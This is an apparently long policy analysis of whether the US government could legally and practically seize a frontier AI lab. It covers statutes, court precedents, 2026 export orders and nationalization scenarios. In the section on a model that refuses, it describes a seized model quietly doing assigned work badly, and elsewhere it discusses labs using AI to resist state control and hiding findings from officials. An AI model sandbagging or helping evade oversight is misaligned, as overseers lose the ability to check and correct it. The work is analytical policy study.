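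The lab's best response would be to ensure that a seizure led to a shutdown. Its leaders could set the systems to stop if they lost control, or persuade key engineers to walk out. Such a threat would provoke a backlash, and they might not be able to carry it out. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their own cloud services, and Epoch AI points out that a lab may lack operational control over the computers used for such sales. If those companies obeyed the government, some customers might keep using the model for weeks after the lab stopped cooperating.

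## The state's legal and coercive powers, and how fast they work

Cloud companies, engineers and police officers are more likely to act against a lab if the order looks lawful. Congress has never passed a law for taking over an AI lab, so a president would have to adapt laws meant for steel mills, weapons exports and foreign enemies. Some of these let officials stop a company's business within a day. Forcing an unwilling company to do new work is much harder, and a government might also need to do that if it wanted to use the lab's AI rather than just switch it off.

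### The Defense Production Act

Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic in February 2026. Title I of the act lets the president make companies accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests the government could use this power to reserve most of the available compute for its own project.

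A lab that received a priority order would normally have 10 or 15 working days to accept or reject it, though in some emergencies the government can demand an answer within hours. Wilful refusal is a crime, with a maximum penalty of a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine is too small to matter to a frontier lab, but the prospect of prison might worry its chief executive. Officials could also ask a judge to order compliance, and defying that order carries separate penalties.

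The Defense Production Act does not let the government take an AI company. The original version allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending. The Act also excludes employment contracts, so officials could not use it to order a particular researcher to work for them.

Congress has to keep renewing the Act, and sometimes does so late. The Act lapsed from October to November 2025, and in December Congress extended it to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A few sections are permanent, but the power to put government orders first is not, so a lab that received an order during a lapse would have a strong reason to refuse it. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed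 energy projects* (2026) reports that the government was still spending DPA money three weeks after the September deadline. This does not prove that the power to compel companies survived, because officials can often spend money that Congress granted before a law lapsed.

### Can the government make a lab retrain a model?

Suppose the military wants to use a lab's model to choose targets, but the lab has trained it to refuse. A priority order could give the military access to the model, but the model would still refuse. The military would need the lab's staff to retrain it, and it is uncertain whether a court would make them.

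The government could argue that the Defense Production Act covers services as well as goods, and that labs already adapt models for particular customers, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. The lab could answer that the Act's regulations let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply, and that although it sells customised models, it has never sold one without safeguards against autonomous killing. A judge would have to decide whether a model without those safeguards is a new product or the existing one with a feature removed.

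The lab could also invoke the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and generally stops the government from forcing people to express things they don't believe. Vagle (2026) writes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether model weights count as speech. The lab loses this argument if a court regards the weights as machinery, but if they are speech, an order to retrain a model might resemble an order to rewrite a newspaper's editorials.

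In the closest precedent, a magistrate judge ordered Apple in February 2016 to write software that would help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. Apple objected that the law did not authorize the order and that computer code is speech. Six weeks later the FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the case, leaving those objections unresolved.

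Even if the government clearly won in court, it might not get the model it wanted. A judge can order a company to retrain a model but would struggle to tell whether the engineers had done their best, and some engineers might resign before doing the work. Officials who had the weights and enough skilled people could retrain the model themselves, without settling what the law can make the lab do.

### Export bans, emergency powers and seizure

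The president has several other powers, but most of them are better suited to stopping a company than to running one.

| Power | What it allows | Why it may not be enough for a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Officials can forbid a company to give foreigners a technology without a licence | They can cut off users but cannot make the lab work for the government |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | The president can declare an emergency, block transactions and freeze property in which foreigners have an interest | The threat must come largely from abroad, and freezing assets does not put officials in charge of research |
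| Selective Service Act (1948), section 18 | The president can take over a plant that refuses certain orders for military supplies | The law covers "articles or materials", which may not include an AI model |
| Compulsory purchase | The government can take property if it pays fair compensation | Congress would probably have to authorise the purchase of a whole lab |
| Criminal law | Prosecutors can charge executives who break the law or defy a court | An arrest does not give officials a working AI system |

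The emergency powers would be most useful against a lab's foreign connections. A president could try to block payments to a data centre abroad or freeze a foreign investor's shares. But courts have limited these powers before. In August 2020 Trump used the 1977 Act to order a ban on dealings with the Chinese-owned video app TikTok. A federal judge blocked the first part of the ban in September, hours before it would have removed TikTok from app stores. The Act exempts "informational materials", and a lab could argue that its chatbot's answers qualify.

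Paying for a lab would be expensive, but a dispute over the price might not delay a takeover much. The Fifth Amendment entitles owners to "just compensation" when the government takes their property, and courts can settle the amount afterwards. Federal law already lets the government use patented inventions and copyrighted works without permission and leaves the owner to sue for payment. That would help less with a lab's most valuable methods, which it keeps secret, because a legal right to use them is of little use until somebody reveals them.

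The threat of prison would probably influence executives more than the threat of losing money. Someone who wilfully breaks export controls can face up to 20 years in prison, compared with one year under the Defense Production Act. Judges can also jail people for contempt until they obey an order. But fighting a takeover in court is legal, so prosecutors would need evidence of a crime, such as destroying files after a judge had ordered the company to preserve them.

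An arrest would work best at a lab where other people could take over and would cooperate. If the AI took instructions only from the chief executive, as might be possible in the highly automated lab that Aschenbrenner imagines, officials would still need that person's help. Courts disagree about whether they can force a suspect to reveal a memorised password. A company has no right against self-incrimination, so a judge could order other employees to open the system, if any of them could.

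The government could enforce these orders with federal agents or troops, and no lab today could hold off either for long. Agents can enter an office on the day a judge signs a warrant. The president could send troops under the Insurrection Act if resistance made it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts.

### The steel seizure of 1952

President Truman's seizure of the steel mills is the best-known American case of a president taking over private companies without a law authorising it. He signed the order on 8 April 1952, a few hours before a strike was due to begin, and Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer took possession of most of the country's mills. The companies went to court that night. The next day one judge refused to intervene, but another, David Pine, issued an injunction on 30 April. An appeals court suspended it the same day.

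The Supreme Court heard the case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, in mid-May. On 2 June, 55 days after Truman's order, it ruled six to three that he had exceeded his powers. Truman had argued that the army in Korea needed steel, but the majority held that his role as commander in chief did not let him seize factories at home.

In a separate opinion that courts still rely on, Justice Robert Jackson reasoned that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's wishes. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize factories during strikes and rejected the idea. The DPA did contain a requisition power in 1952, but the government's lawyers told the court that its procedure was too cumbersome for the crisis.

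A lab could argue that its case is even stronger, because Congress has since let that requisition power expire. The government would probably answer that a lapse in 1953 is weak evidence of what Congress wants done with AI. It might also find today's judges more deferential on military matters, as the Washington appeals court was when it upheld Anthropic's supply-chain-risk designation.

A court victory like the steel companies' might not last, because Congress could pass a law authorising the takeover. Truman asked Congress to decide what should happen to the mills, and it did nothing. But Congress can act quickly when it is frightened, as it did when it authorised military force three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. If it authorised the takeover of a lab, *Youngstown* would be far less useful to the company, which would have to show that the law itself was unconstitutional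 or argue about compensation.

The case is also a weaker precedent for delay than the 55 days suggest, because the government held the mills for almost the whole period. The lawsuit determined how long the companies had to wait to get their property back. That was tolerable for steel mills, since Sawyer could return them much as he had found them. Officials who seized a lab could copy its model weights on the first day. A judge could later order them to delete every copy, but would find it very hard to check that an intelligence agency had done so.

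To delay a takeover, a lab would therefore need an injunction before officials got in. Modern courts can act faster than Judge Pine did. In March 2026 Judge Lin suspended the measures against Anthropic 17 days after the company sued, and judges can issue temporary orders within hours. But the lab would need to know the takeover was coming, and a government that feared a lawsuit would have good reason to keep its plans secret.

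### What 55 days would be worth to a lab

Even if a lab kept control of its systems for 55 days and went on improving them, it would not gain much. If OpenAI's agents kept improving as they did in 2026, their success rate on research tasks that take two to four hours would rise by about 6 percentage points in that time. They would be somewhat better research assistants, but the government could still use the police against the lab.

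Since the government could rent a rival's model, the lab also needs its lead to grow during the delay. A simple way to measure that lead is in months of progress at the nearest rival's pace. If a delay lasts T months and the lab progresses r times as fast as the rival, the lead changes by

T × (r − 1)

Since 55 days is about 1.8 months, the results vary enormously with r.

| What happens during the 55 days | r | Change in the lab's lead |
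|---|---|---|
| The lab and its rival improve at the same speed | 1 | None |
| Only the lab automates its research, and makes three years' progress in four months | 9 | Gains about 14 months |
| A court or the government freezes the lab's research | 0 | Loses about 1.8 months |

The middle case uses the pace of progress that Davidson considers 40 percent likely once AI research is fully automated, and assumes that progress is steady over the four months. A lab in that position might become able to resist the government during the delay, even if it couldn't at the start. But its rivals would be trying to automate their research too, and if they succeeded at about the same time, r would fall back towards 1.

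The last case shows why a lab would care what it could do during the lawsuit. A judge who wanted to be fair to both sides might bar officials from entering the lab and bar the lab from training new models. That order would protect the company's property, but a rival two months behind would nearly catch up.

Delay can help the government as well. Officials could use the time to connect a rival's model to their systems, recruit people who know how to run the lab's AI, or get a bill through Congress. A lab that expects to gain more from delay than the government will has reason to delay wherever it can, and it can do so without suing. It could ask officials to clarify the order, negotiate over which of them are cleared to see the weights, or hand over documents in a sequence that makes them hard to use. A lab whose lead is shrinking would do better to bargain early.

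### The order against Fable and Mythos

In June 2026 the US government showed how fast it can cut off access to a model. A few days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, Amazon researchers found a way round its safeguards that could have helped people carry out cyberattacks. According to the newsletter article *Lessons Being Learned with Fable*, Amazon told senior officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, and by the following evening the Commerce Department had sent Anthropic a letter putting Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 under export controls.

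The letter ordered Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. That included the company's own foreign employees (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic is complying with a government order*). Anthropic said the government's reasoning was wrong but complied within hours, according to export lawyer Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. It took both models offline (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*). An online service cannot easily tell which of its users are foreign, so the order had much the same effect as a ban on all users.

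Little published evidence supported such a drastic step. Anthropic said it had tested the model with officials and received assurances that it was safe. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, notes that the government justified the controls with verbal evidence and that nobody reported an expert evaluation. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the letter "standardless". He pointed out that Amodei had argued that same month for letting the government block dangerous models, but with decisions based on outside assessment and protected against political favouritism.

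Lawyers disagreed about whether the order was legal. Loveless thinks it was a natural use of export controls, which have always covered intangible technology and software. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog expresses doubt that letting someone use a model on a company's servers counts as an export, since the user receives answers and not the model. Rozenshtein had suggested that some answers might themselves be controlled technology, if they contained information needed to make a restricted item. But according to the essay, the letter named the two models and did not identify any such items.

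A lawsuit would have been difficult as well as slow. Congress has exempted export-control decisions from the law companies normally use to challenge federal agencies, so Anthropic would have needed narrower arguments, such as that Commerce had plainly exceeded its authority or violated the Constitution. Just Security, an online law journal, had predicted that courts would immediately block any attempt to license AI models without a plausible basis in statute. Courts may still do so, but the government got what it wanted within hours because Anthropic complied before any judge had considered the matter.

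Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns. Anthropic restored the models the next day. The controls had lasted 18 days, about a third of the time the courts took to decide *Youngstown*. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI, also in response to pressure, limited its release of GPT-5.6 to organisations the government had vetted, and that the company said this arrangement should not become the long-term default.

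Officials have since turned this kind of control into a system. They reportedly finalised the unpublished "voluntary" framework in early August, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The paper also says that in October outsiders did not know, among other things, which models the framework covered or whether labs could share them with foreign governments. A lab would have trouble challenging such rules in court if it could not tell the judge exactly what they were.

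The June order is strong evidence that the government can stop a cooperative lab from distributing a model. Anthropic could obey the order by switching off a service, and anyone could check whether Fable was still available. The order worked partly because Anthropic had not published the weights. If it had, neither the company nor the government could have recalled the copies. A lab could threaten to publish its weights if officials tried to take it over. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the government only a narrow path to regulating models with public weights.

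But the order did not put officials in charge of Anthropic's research or require the company to hand over the weights, explain its methods or train anything for the government. A lab could lose every customer for 18 days and still have a better model by the end if its staff could keep working. The ban on foreign employees using the models came closest to interfering with that work, because AI labs rely heavily on foreign researchers and increasingly on their own models.

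### The pause in cryptography research

According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the government went further in the autumn and asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause a line of research, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. While testing unreleased models, the two labs had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had told the government.

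VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all the labs complied. But according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), two anonymous sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused, Anthropic since October and Google since November. In the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the two companies said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They did not mention a pause, and they endorsed the view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. This suggests that they were unhappy with the request, though they did not deny pausing.

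The NSA has also proposed rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and let the agency see important results first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be legal requirements or who would enforce them. Clearances usually apply to people doing government work and have rarely restricted theoretical science. In the 1990s the government tried to control the use and export of strong encryption software, and eventually failed. This time it has some industry support, since Altman said decisions about code-breaking research were the government's to make.

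Cooperating may set the labs back. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If a Chinese lab kept working on cryptography throughout the pause, it could have closed around two-thirds of that gap in that field. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not.

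A research pause is also much harder to check than the withdrawal of a product. Customers notice at once when a model goes offline, but a few researchers could keep working on a mathematical problem inside the company, or leave an AI working on it overnight, without anyone outside noticing. The NSA would need people or monitoring software inside the lab to be sure the work had stopped. It learned of the weaknesses only because the labs chose to report them, and a lab preparing to resist a takeover would have strong reason to hide such a discovery.

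## Whether a seizure would capture the capability

A government that seized a lab's model weights and data centres could probably run the lab's best model. It would have more trouble building the next one, because that depends on people and working habits that officials can't seize. Even if the courts upheld the takeover and officials gained physical control of the lab, what the state acquired could lose most of its value within months.

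Whether that would count as a failure depends on what the government wanted. If officials feared that the lab would use its AI against them, they might be satisfied even if the lab fell apart after the seizure. If they needed the AI for one short operation, the existing model might be enough. Schneier on Security proposes nationalizing AI companies that fail in the financial markets and turning them into public laboratories, which could be useful without leading the field. But a government that wants to stay ahead of China for years needs the lab to keep improving its models.

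### Allard's scenario

*Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* (2026), by the software engineer John Allard, describes step by step how a government could lose a lab's lead by taking control of it. Allard spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, and his undated personal page names OpenAI as his employer. His scenario is a thought experiment based on the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. He leaves the legal questions aside, assumes that a determined government will get its way, and asks what would be lost.

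Allard argues that AI research has no reliable recipe. Teams choose the settings for a training run partly by guesswork, and some runs succeed or disappoint for reasons nobody understands. Judging which results to trust takes tacit knowledge, and he thinks a handful of researchers can determine whether a lab leads the field or is average. California doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining competitors, and many of the most important researchers are already rich enough to leave.

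In the scenario, the government first forces Anthropic to supply an existing Claude model without the usual contractual restrictions. That model falls behind the frontier within three months, so officials demand the newest one. Anthropic hands it over, but the model refuses work it connects with automated killing or domestic surveillance. The government demands a version that doesn't refuse and, after a legal fight, gets it.

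Employees respond by working fewer late nights and writing more cautious messages, and the new version takes twice as long as usual. Three or four important people leave within a month, probably starting with senior alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended. Reorganising their teams slows down everyone else. Investors worry that the state could requisition what they have paid for, and the lab struggles to raise money for the compute it has already ordered.

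The government can't let the lab fail, because big cloud companies are counting on the lab's orders. It guarantees the lab's debts in return for board seats and more classified work. Security clearances divide the staff, and employees who came for the money leave as their shares lose value. Customers leave too, so the lab loses data it used to improve its models, and the government ends up controlling a lab that has lost its lead.

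### The weakest links

Events have cast more doubt on the predicted fall in investment than on any other step in the argument. Shortly after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, the policy writer Anton Leicht, in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, called the implications dire for a company preparing to sell shares to the public. But Anthropic later signed huge deals for compute and filed to go public in October. This is only a partial test, since a court suspended some of the measures within weeks and nobody forced Anthropic to retrain a model.

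Long delays to new releases might do more financial damage. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), says labs recover much of the cost of training a model in the few months before competitors catch up. The research could still continue, because the government could afford the compute, but employees would lose money on their shares.

The departures are more plausible, because money and chips alone have not been enough to lead the field. Allard notes that Meta hired top researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind for tens of millions of dollars each and still hadn't caught up by early 2026. Leicht adds in *The Moonshot* that xAI was renting its compute to Anthropic. But Allard also says that the leading labs overtake one another within weeks. They could hardly do that if the crucial knowledge stayed with a few people at one company, so much of it must spread as researchers change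 jobs. A government might therefore be able to hire replacements from competitors, if they were willing to come.

Officials could also give the seized lab's files to a more cooperative company. Allard thinks that company would know how to use extra chips, but might struggle with methods designed for a different kind of model. Officials could instead pressure the many researchers who need visas, though he warns that this might do more harm than seizing chips or files.

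The scenario also assumes that close competitors are ready to overtake the lab as soon as it slows down. In a late takeover, the lab might be much further ahead. If it leads the rival that the government fears by L months, and after the seizure it progresses at a fraction r of that rival's pace, its lead lasts

L ÷ (1 − r) months.

Allard put American labs about seven months ahead of Chinese ones in early 2026. A lab with that lead would stay ahead for seven months if its research stopped, 14 months if it worked at half the Chinese pace, and 35 months at 80 percent of it. A government that expected to settle matters within two years could accept a moderate slowdown. But if the rival had automated its research and the seized lab's researchers still worked by hand, the lab's pace could be close to zero relative to the rival's.

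### When a lab needs fewer people

Allard accepts that his argument may not hold for long. It relies on researchers who can walk out, and every frontier lab is trying to automate their work. He expects jobs in support, operations and finance to shrink first, followed by software engineering. He doesn't know whether AI can replace the core researchers. The last 50 people at a lab may keep enormous leverage, or the number of irreplaceable people may fall faster than anyone expects.

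As the workforce shrinks, a small group of executives makes more of the decisions. Governments know how to deal with executives. They can demand board seats, replace a company's leaders, or threaten them with personal liability. Allard compares a lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers, which fails under pressure, with one where 15 executives oversee largely automated research. The second lab looks much more like a defence contractor. A patient government could wait until the staff mattered less and then take control without losing the lead. Allard thinks this may be the most likely outcome in the long run, although politicians have strong incentives to act sooner.

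A lab's headcount is a poor guide to when that moment will come. OpenAI grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people in about a year, according to a former employee's account that Willison (2025) discusses. A company can hire thousands of people to sell and maintain its products while its research depends on fewer and fewer people.

Automation can make it harder for a government to gain control of a lab but easier to keep the research going afterwards. Allard's argument is therefore compatible with the idea that a lab becomes harder to take over as its AI improves, though it seems to contradict it. A government that wants to stay ahead has to do both, so its chance of success is the chance of gaining control multiplied by the chance of then keeping the research going. The table uses invented numbers.

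| State of the lab | Chance of gaining control | Chance of then keeping the lead | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research depends on hundreds of people | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| Research is mostly automated, but the lab can't resist the state | 70% | 70% | 49% |
| Research is fully automated, and the lab can resist | 10% | 90% | 9% |

With these numbers, the government does best to wait a while and then act before the lab becomes too strong. That moment would be hard to choose in practice. If AI started to improve itself quickly, the middle stage might last only a few months, and officials might not know it had begun.

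### Who can run the automated lab

If the executives cooperate, Allard's argument is the stronger one. The research system keeps running under new orders, and it matters little if employees resign in protest. In a lab that still depends on its staff, the executives' consent helps the government less, because they can't make unhappy researchers do their best work.

If the executives refuse but other people can run the system, the government has to remove the executives before they can use the AI to resist. Automation then helps the government continue the lab's work, because agents that run experiments can leave instructions, code and results in files, which lets officials seize some knowledge that used to be tacit. But automation also removes a check on the executives, since a chief executive who defied a court would no longer need researchers who might walk out. If the lab is already strong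 enough to hold off the state, its growing capability matters more than its smaller staff.

If the executives refuse and outsiders can't run the system without them, the government gets a model it may be able to use but not improve. Fifteen executives can agree to refuse more easily than 200 researchers can, but how much this helps them resist depends on how many of them are needed to operate the system. If each independently has a 90 percent chance of refusing, and any one of them can operate the system, the government has a 79 percent chance of getting the help it needs. That chance falls to 10 percent if only the chief executive can operate it, and to practically zero if all 15 have to take part.

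In reality, colleagues influence one another, and the threat of prison might change several minds at once. Still, a government would improve its chances if its own people learned to run the system before any dispute. Officials stationed permanently in the lab could learn this if the lab let them do more than watch.

### A model that refuses

Even if everyone cooperated, the AI might not do what the government wants. In Allard's scenario, Claude won't sort intercepted messages that might come from domestic surveillance. Its refusals are in the weights, so officials can't remove them by switching off a separate filter. The refusals wouldn't rule out every use, though, since a model that refuses to choose targets might still repair an agency's software.

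To retrain the model, officials would need examples of the behaviour they wanted, engineers who could run the training, and tests to check that they hadn't damaged the model's other abilities. This is probably less difficult technically than Anthropic suggests in the scenario. It argues that nobody fully understands how a model's intelligence is related to its alignment, so the government can't specify the product it is demanding. That argument is useful in court, but people have removed refusals from many models with public weights with a modest amount of extra training. If the government had a capable team in place, it could probably do the same to a seized model, though a frontier model might take longer.

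A model that accepted a task and did it badly would be harder to deal with than one that refused. Officials can see a refusal, but they might not notice poor work unless they had another model's results to compare it with. The problem would be worse in an automated lab, where the seized model would help build its successor. It could do that work badly too, or pass on the behaviour that officials were trying to remove. Officials would then need people who understood the research well enough to check it, and those people might have just resigned.

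### Oil in Mexico and Iran

Governments have seized industries that depended on outside experts. When Mexico nationalized its oil industry in 1938 and Iran did the same in 1951, foreign companies withdrew their expertise and tried to stop the new owners from selling oil abroad.

Mexico's president, Lázaro Cárdenas, took over the country's oil industry on 18 March 1938, after the companies defied a Supreme Court ruling in a wage dispute. The table is in millions of barrels and is based on figures from Rippy's *The Nationalized Oil Industry of Mexico* (1957).

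| Year | Output | Used in Mexico | Exported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1937 | 46.9 | 23.8 | 23.1 |
| 1938 | 39.8 | 30.6 | 9.2 |
| 1940 | 44.8 | 31.5 | 13.3 |
| 1945 | 43.9 | 35.9 | 7.9 |
| 1950 | 73.9 | 50.5 | 23.4 |

Output fell by 15 percent in the first year, while exports fell by 60 percent. By 1939 output had partly recovered, to 42.5 million barrels (Armstrong, 1940, *Petroleum Development in Mexico during 1939*). It then dropped to 33 million in 1942, during the Second World War, and did not pass its 1937 level until 1946.

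So Mexico could keep existing wells running without the foreign companies, partly because the workers supported the government. They had begun seizing loading terminals before Cárdenas acted, and the industry employed about 23,000 people in 1939, up from 16,000 in 1937, according to *The Empire Struck Back*. The companies' boycott was also only partly effective. American, Belgian and Dutch courts refused to enforce it, middlemen arranged barter deals with Germany and Italy, and Mexicans bought more of the oil themselves.

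Mexico had more trouble expanding production. Most of the older fields were already in decline before the seizure, so the new managers were not solely responsible. Growth came from Poza Rica, a field that a British-owned company had found in 1930. *Petroleum Development in Mexico during 1937* (Garfias and Fernandez, 1938) reports that the field's output rose from 14.2 million barrels in 1936 to 18.6 million in 1937. Mexico needed foreign capital to develop it further. In 1943, after Mexico had agreed to compensate the American companies, the US Export-Import Bank lent $10 million for Poza Rica and a new refinery.

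Iran did much worse. In 1950 the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company produced about 700,000 barrels a day and owned the world's largest refinery, at Abadan (Time). Iran's original agreement with the British reserved unskilled work for Iranians but let foreigners fill the technical posts, from foreman to manager (Jefroudi 2017, *If I deserve it, it should be paid to me*). So Iranians had little chance to learn how to run the industry. After nationalization, almost all of the 3,500 British oilmen left. The last 322 sailed away on a British cruiser (Time, *Darkness in Abadan*). In later talks, Britain insisted that its technicians would work only under British managers (CIA, *Current Outlook in Iran*).

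But the embargo hit Iran before the last experts had gone. *The Collapse Narrative* (2019) reports that exports had fallen to zero by September 1951, and the last British employees left in October. The big oil companies controlled the world's tankers and could produce more oil elsewhere. Exports resumed on a large scale only after the CIA and British intelligence helped overthrow Prime Minister Mohammed Mossadegh in August 1953. The new government effectively reversed the nationalization by signing an agreement with a consortium of foreign companies.

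A government that seized an AI lab for its own army and intelligence agencies would be closer to Mexico's position, since it could use the product at home. A boycott by foreign customers would cost it money but would not stop the model from working. However, AI loses value much faster than oil. Mexico's oil was still worth selling after the eight years it took to restore production, whereas a lab that took even one year to recover could be too far behind to matter. The government could also expect less help from the lab's researchers than Cárdenas got from the oil workers, who had a grievance against their employers.

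### China's need for willing researchers

China's government can give orders to its AI companies much more easily than Washington can. The Cairo Review argues that this power doesn't guarantee good results, because the companies still need excellent engineers, contact with other researchers, paying customers and room to experiment. Even with privileged access to state compute, a nationalized lab could fall behind if its best people left or if it had to wait for officials to approve its decisions.

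Beijing seems aware of the problem. Its policy documents promise better pay, more help attracting talent and easier movement between companies and research institutes, and a 2025 law reaffirmed the role of private firms. State-owned companies build large computing facilities that private labs can use. The Cairo Review expects the government to take formal ownership only in unusual circumstances, for example if an indispensable lab resisted its guidance and lighter controls had failed.

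These documents are evidence of what officials worry about, but they don't prove that more control would slow a lab down. Chinese labs have stayed within months of the American leaders despite closer supervision, so the present level of control evidently allows strong research, though a full takeover might not. Automation could reduce that risk in China sooner than in the United States, because Beijing already has ways to direct a lab's executives and would no longer have to keep so many researchers happy.

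## Whether a government would act before it was too late

A takeover would come too late only if the government had let a lab grow strong enough to resist it. Some writers think no government would allow that, because officials would see the danger coming and act while they still could. States have started wars to stop rivals from overtaking them, based on the same reasoning, and political scientists have worked out when that reasoning holds.

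### The preventive argument

The preventive argument is that the government should take over the lab now if three conditions hold. The first is that officials expect their position to get worse, because the lab's AI is improving faster than anything they could use against it. The second is that the lab cannot make a promise of restraint they can rely on. The third is that taking over the lab now would harm them less than living with a stronger lab later.

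A bargain can fail because a side that is growing stronger cannot bind itself not to use its future strength. This is called a commitment problem, and it makes a lab's promise to the government unreliable. Suppose a chief executive offers to obey every future order if the government leaves the company alone. Even if the executive is sincere, once the lab can defeat the government, nobody can enforce the deal, and the lab can demand a better one. Officials can foresee this, so they have little reason to rely on the offer.

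Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, used this problem to explain why states fight at all. War destroys things, so there should always be a settlement that leaves both sides better off than fighting, but they may still fight if nobody can enforce it. In Fearon's model, a declining state can have good reason to attack even though both sides agree on how strong each is and fully understand each other's motives. It fears the peace terms it would have to accept once its rival had grown, rather than a later invasion. Fearon's example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. The United States did not want Iraq to control enough oil to drive a hard bargain, even though it did not expect Iraq to invade America. A government might likewise take over a lab even if it did not expect the lab to stage a coup.

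Unlike a state, a lab is subject to courts and police. It can make binding promises today, such as admitting government inspectors, because a court can punish executives who lock them out. Those promises stop being binding only if the lab becomes able to defy the courts, so officials face a serious commitment problem only if they expect that to happen.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that bargaining breaks down when power shifts quickly and by a large amount. In one version of the model, a fight destroys a fraction d of what is at stake, and both sides care a great deal about the future. The declining side should then fight if waiting would reduce its chance of winning by more than

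d ÷ (1 − d).

If a takeover fight would destroy a fifth of what the lab is worth, the government should act when waiting would cut its chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. If the fight would destroy two-fifths, the threshold rises to 67 points. If it would destroy half, even certain defeat later would not justify acting now. This result depends on the model's assumption that a later fight would do just as much damage, so the lab would still offer the government a decent share to avoid one. A lab whose AI could win without any damage would have no such reason to make that offer.

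The more a seizure would wreck the lab, for instance by driving away its researchers, the weaker the case for acting early.

### When waiting helps the state

Governments have often done well by waiting. In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon described the "obsolescing bargain" between foreign companies and the countries where they invest. As Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004) explain in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, a mining company can choose between countries and get generous terms before it invests, but it cannot move the mine once it is built. The government can then raise taxes or take the mine over, and local firms may have learned enough to run it. The government therefore gets stronger with time, the opposite of what happens in the preventive argument.

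A company can protect itself with allies. When Chile nationalized its copper industry in 1971, the American company Kennecott had built alliances inside and outside the country, and it recovered nearly the full value of its investment. Anaconda, another American company, had no allies in Chile and received nothing.

A lab's data centres resemble copper mines because they are expensive and can't be moved, but its models are different because the government keeps wanting the next one. Eden and colleagues say that a bargain need not obsolesce if the company keeps supplying new technology. They cite research on foreign carmakers in Mexico, which found that the government was strongest before the carmakers arrived, and that the carmakers gained power once they had ties with local suppliers and dealers. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing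 countries*, studied 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries. He found no built-in tendency for bargains to obsolesce in manufacturing, although there was already strong evidence that they do in industries such as mining and oil.

Frontier labs look more like the carmakers, so a government that waits can't count on getting stronger. The carmakers improved their terms but never became able to defy the Mexican state. Their history is a reason to expect labs to bargain well, though it gives little evidence of whether labs could prevent a takeover.

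### How a careful government could end up late

A government that isn't sure how strong a lab will become may have good reason to wait. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose taking over the lab now is worth 60 to the state. If it waits, it gets 15 in the meantime from the lab's work. After that, its position is worth 20 if the lab has become decisive against the government, or 60 if it hasn't and a takeover is still possible. If q is the chance that the lab becomes decisive, waiting is worth

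15 + 20q + 60(1 − q) = 75 − 40q.

Waiting is worth more on average than the 60 from acting now as long as q, the chance of being too late, is below 37.5 percent. A government that puts that chance at 30 percent should therefore wait, for an average of 63. If its estimate is right, it will still be late three times in ten and get 35 instead of 60, even though waiting was the rational choice.

The risk also builds up over time. If the lab has a 20 percent chance of becoming decisive each year, the government is right to wait every year, but the lab has a 59 percent chance of becoming decisive within four years.

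The threshold depends heavily on what officials think they could lose.

| Change to the example | Take over now if q is above |
|---|---|
| None | 37.5% |
| A decisive lab would leave the state with nothing | 25% |
| A decisive lab would overthrow the government, which counts this as a loss of 100 | 9% |
| A later takeover, if still possible, would be worth 80, because the lab would depend less on its staff | 58% |
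| A takeover is worth only 40, now or later, because researchers would leave | 75% |

Two officials who agree about how fast AI is improving could still disagree about whether to act, if one fears a coup and the other fears losing the researchers. A single alarming report could also lead a government that had left a lab alone to seize it within weeks.

### Thompson on rival power bases

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, doubts that a state would let a lab with decisive AI exist. In *Anthropic and Alignment*, published there in March 2026, days after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, he calls international law fake because nobody can enforce it against powerful states, so what matters is who can use force. The United States can bomb Iran but not North Korea, because North Korea has nuclear weapons.

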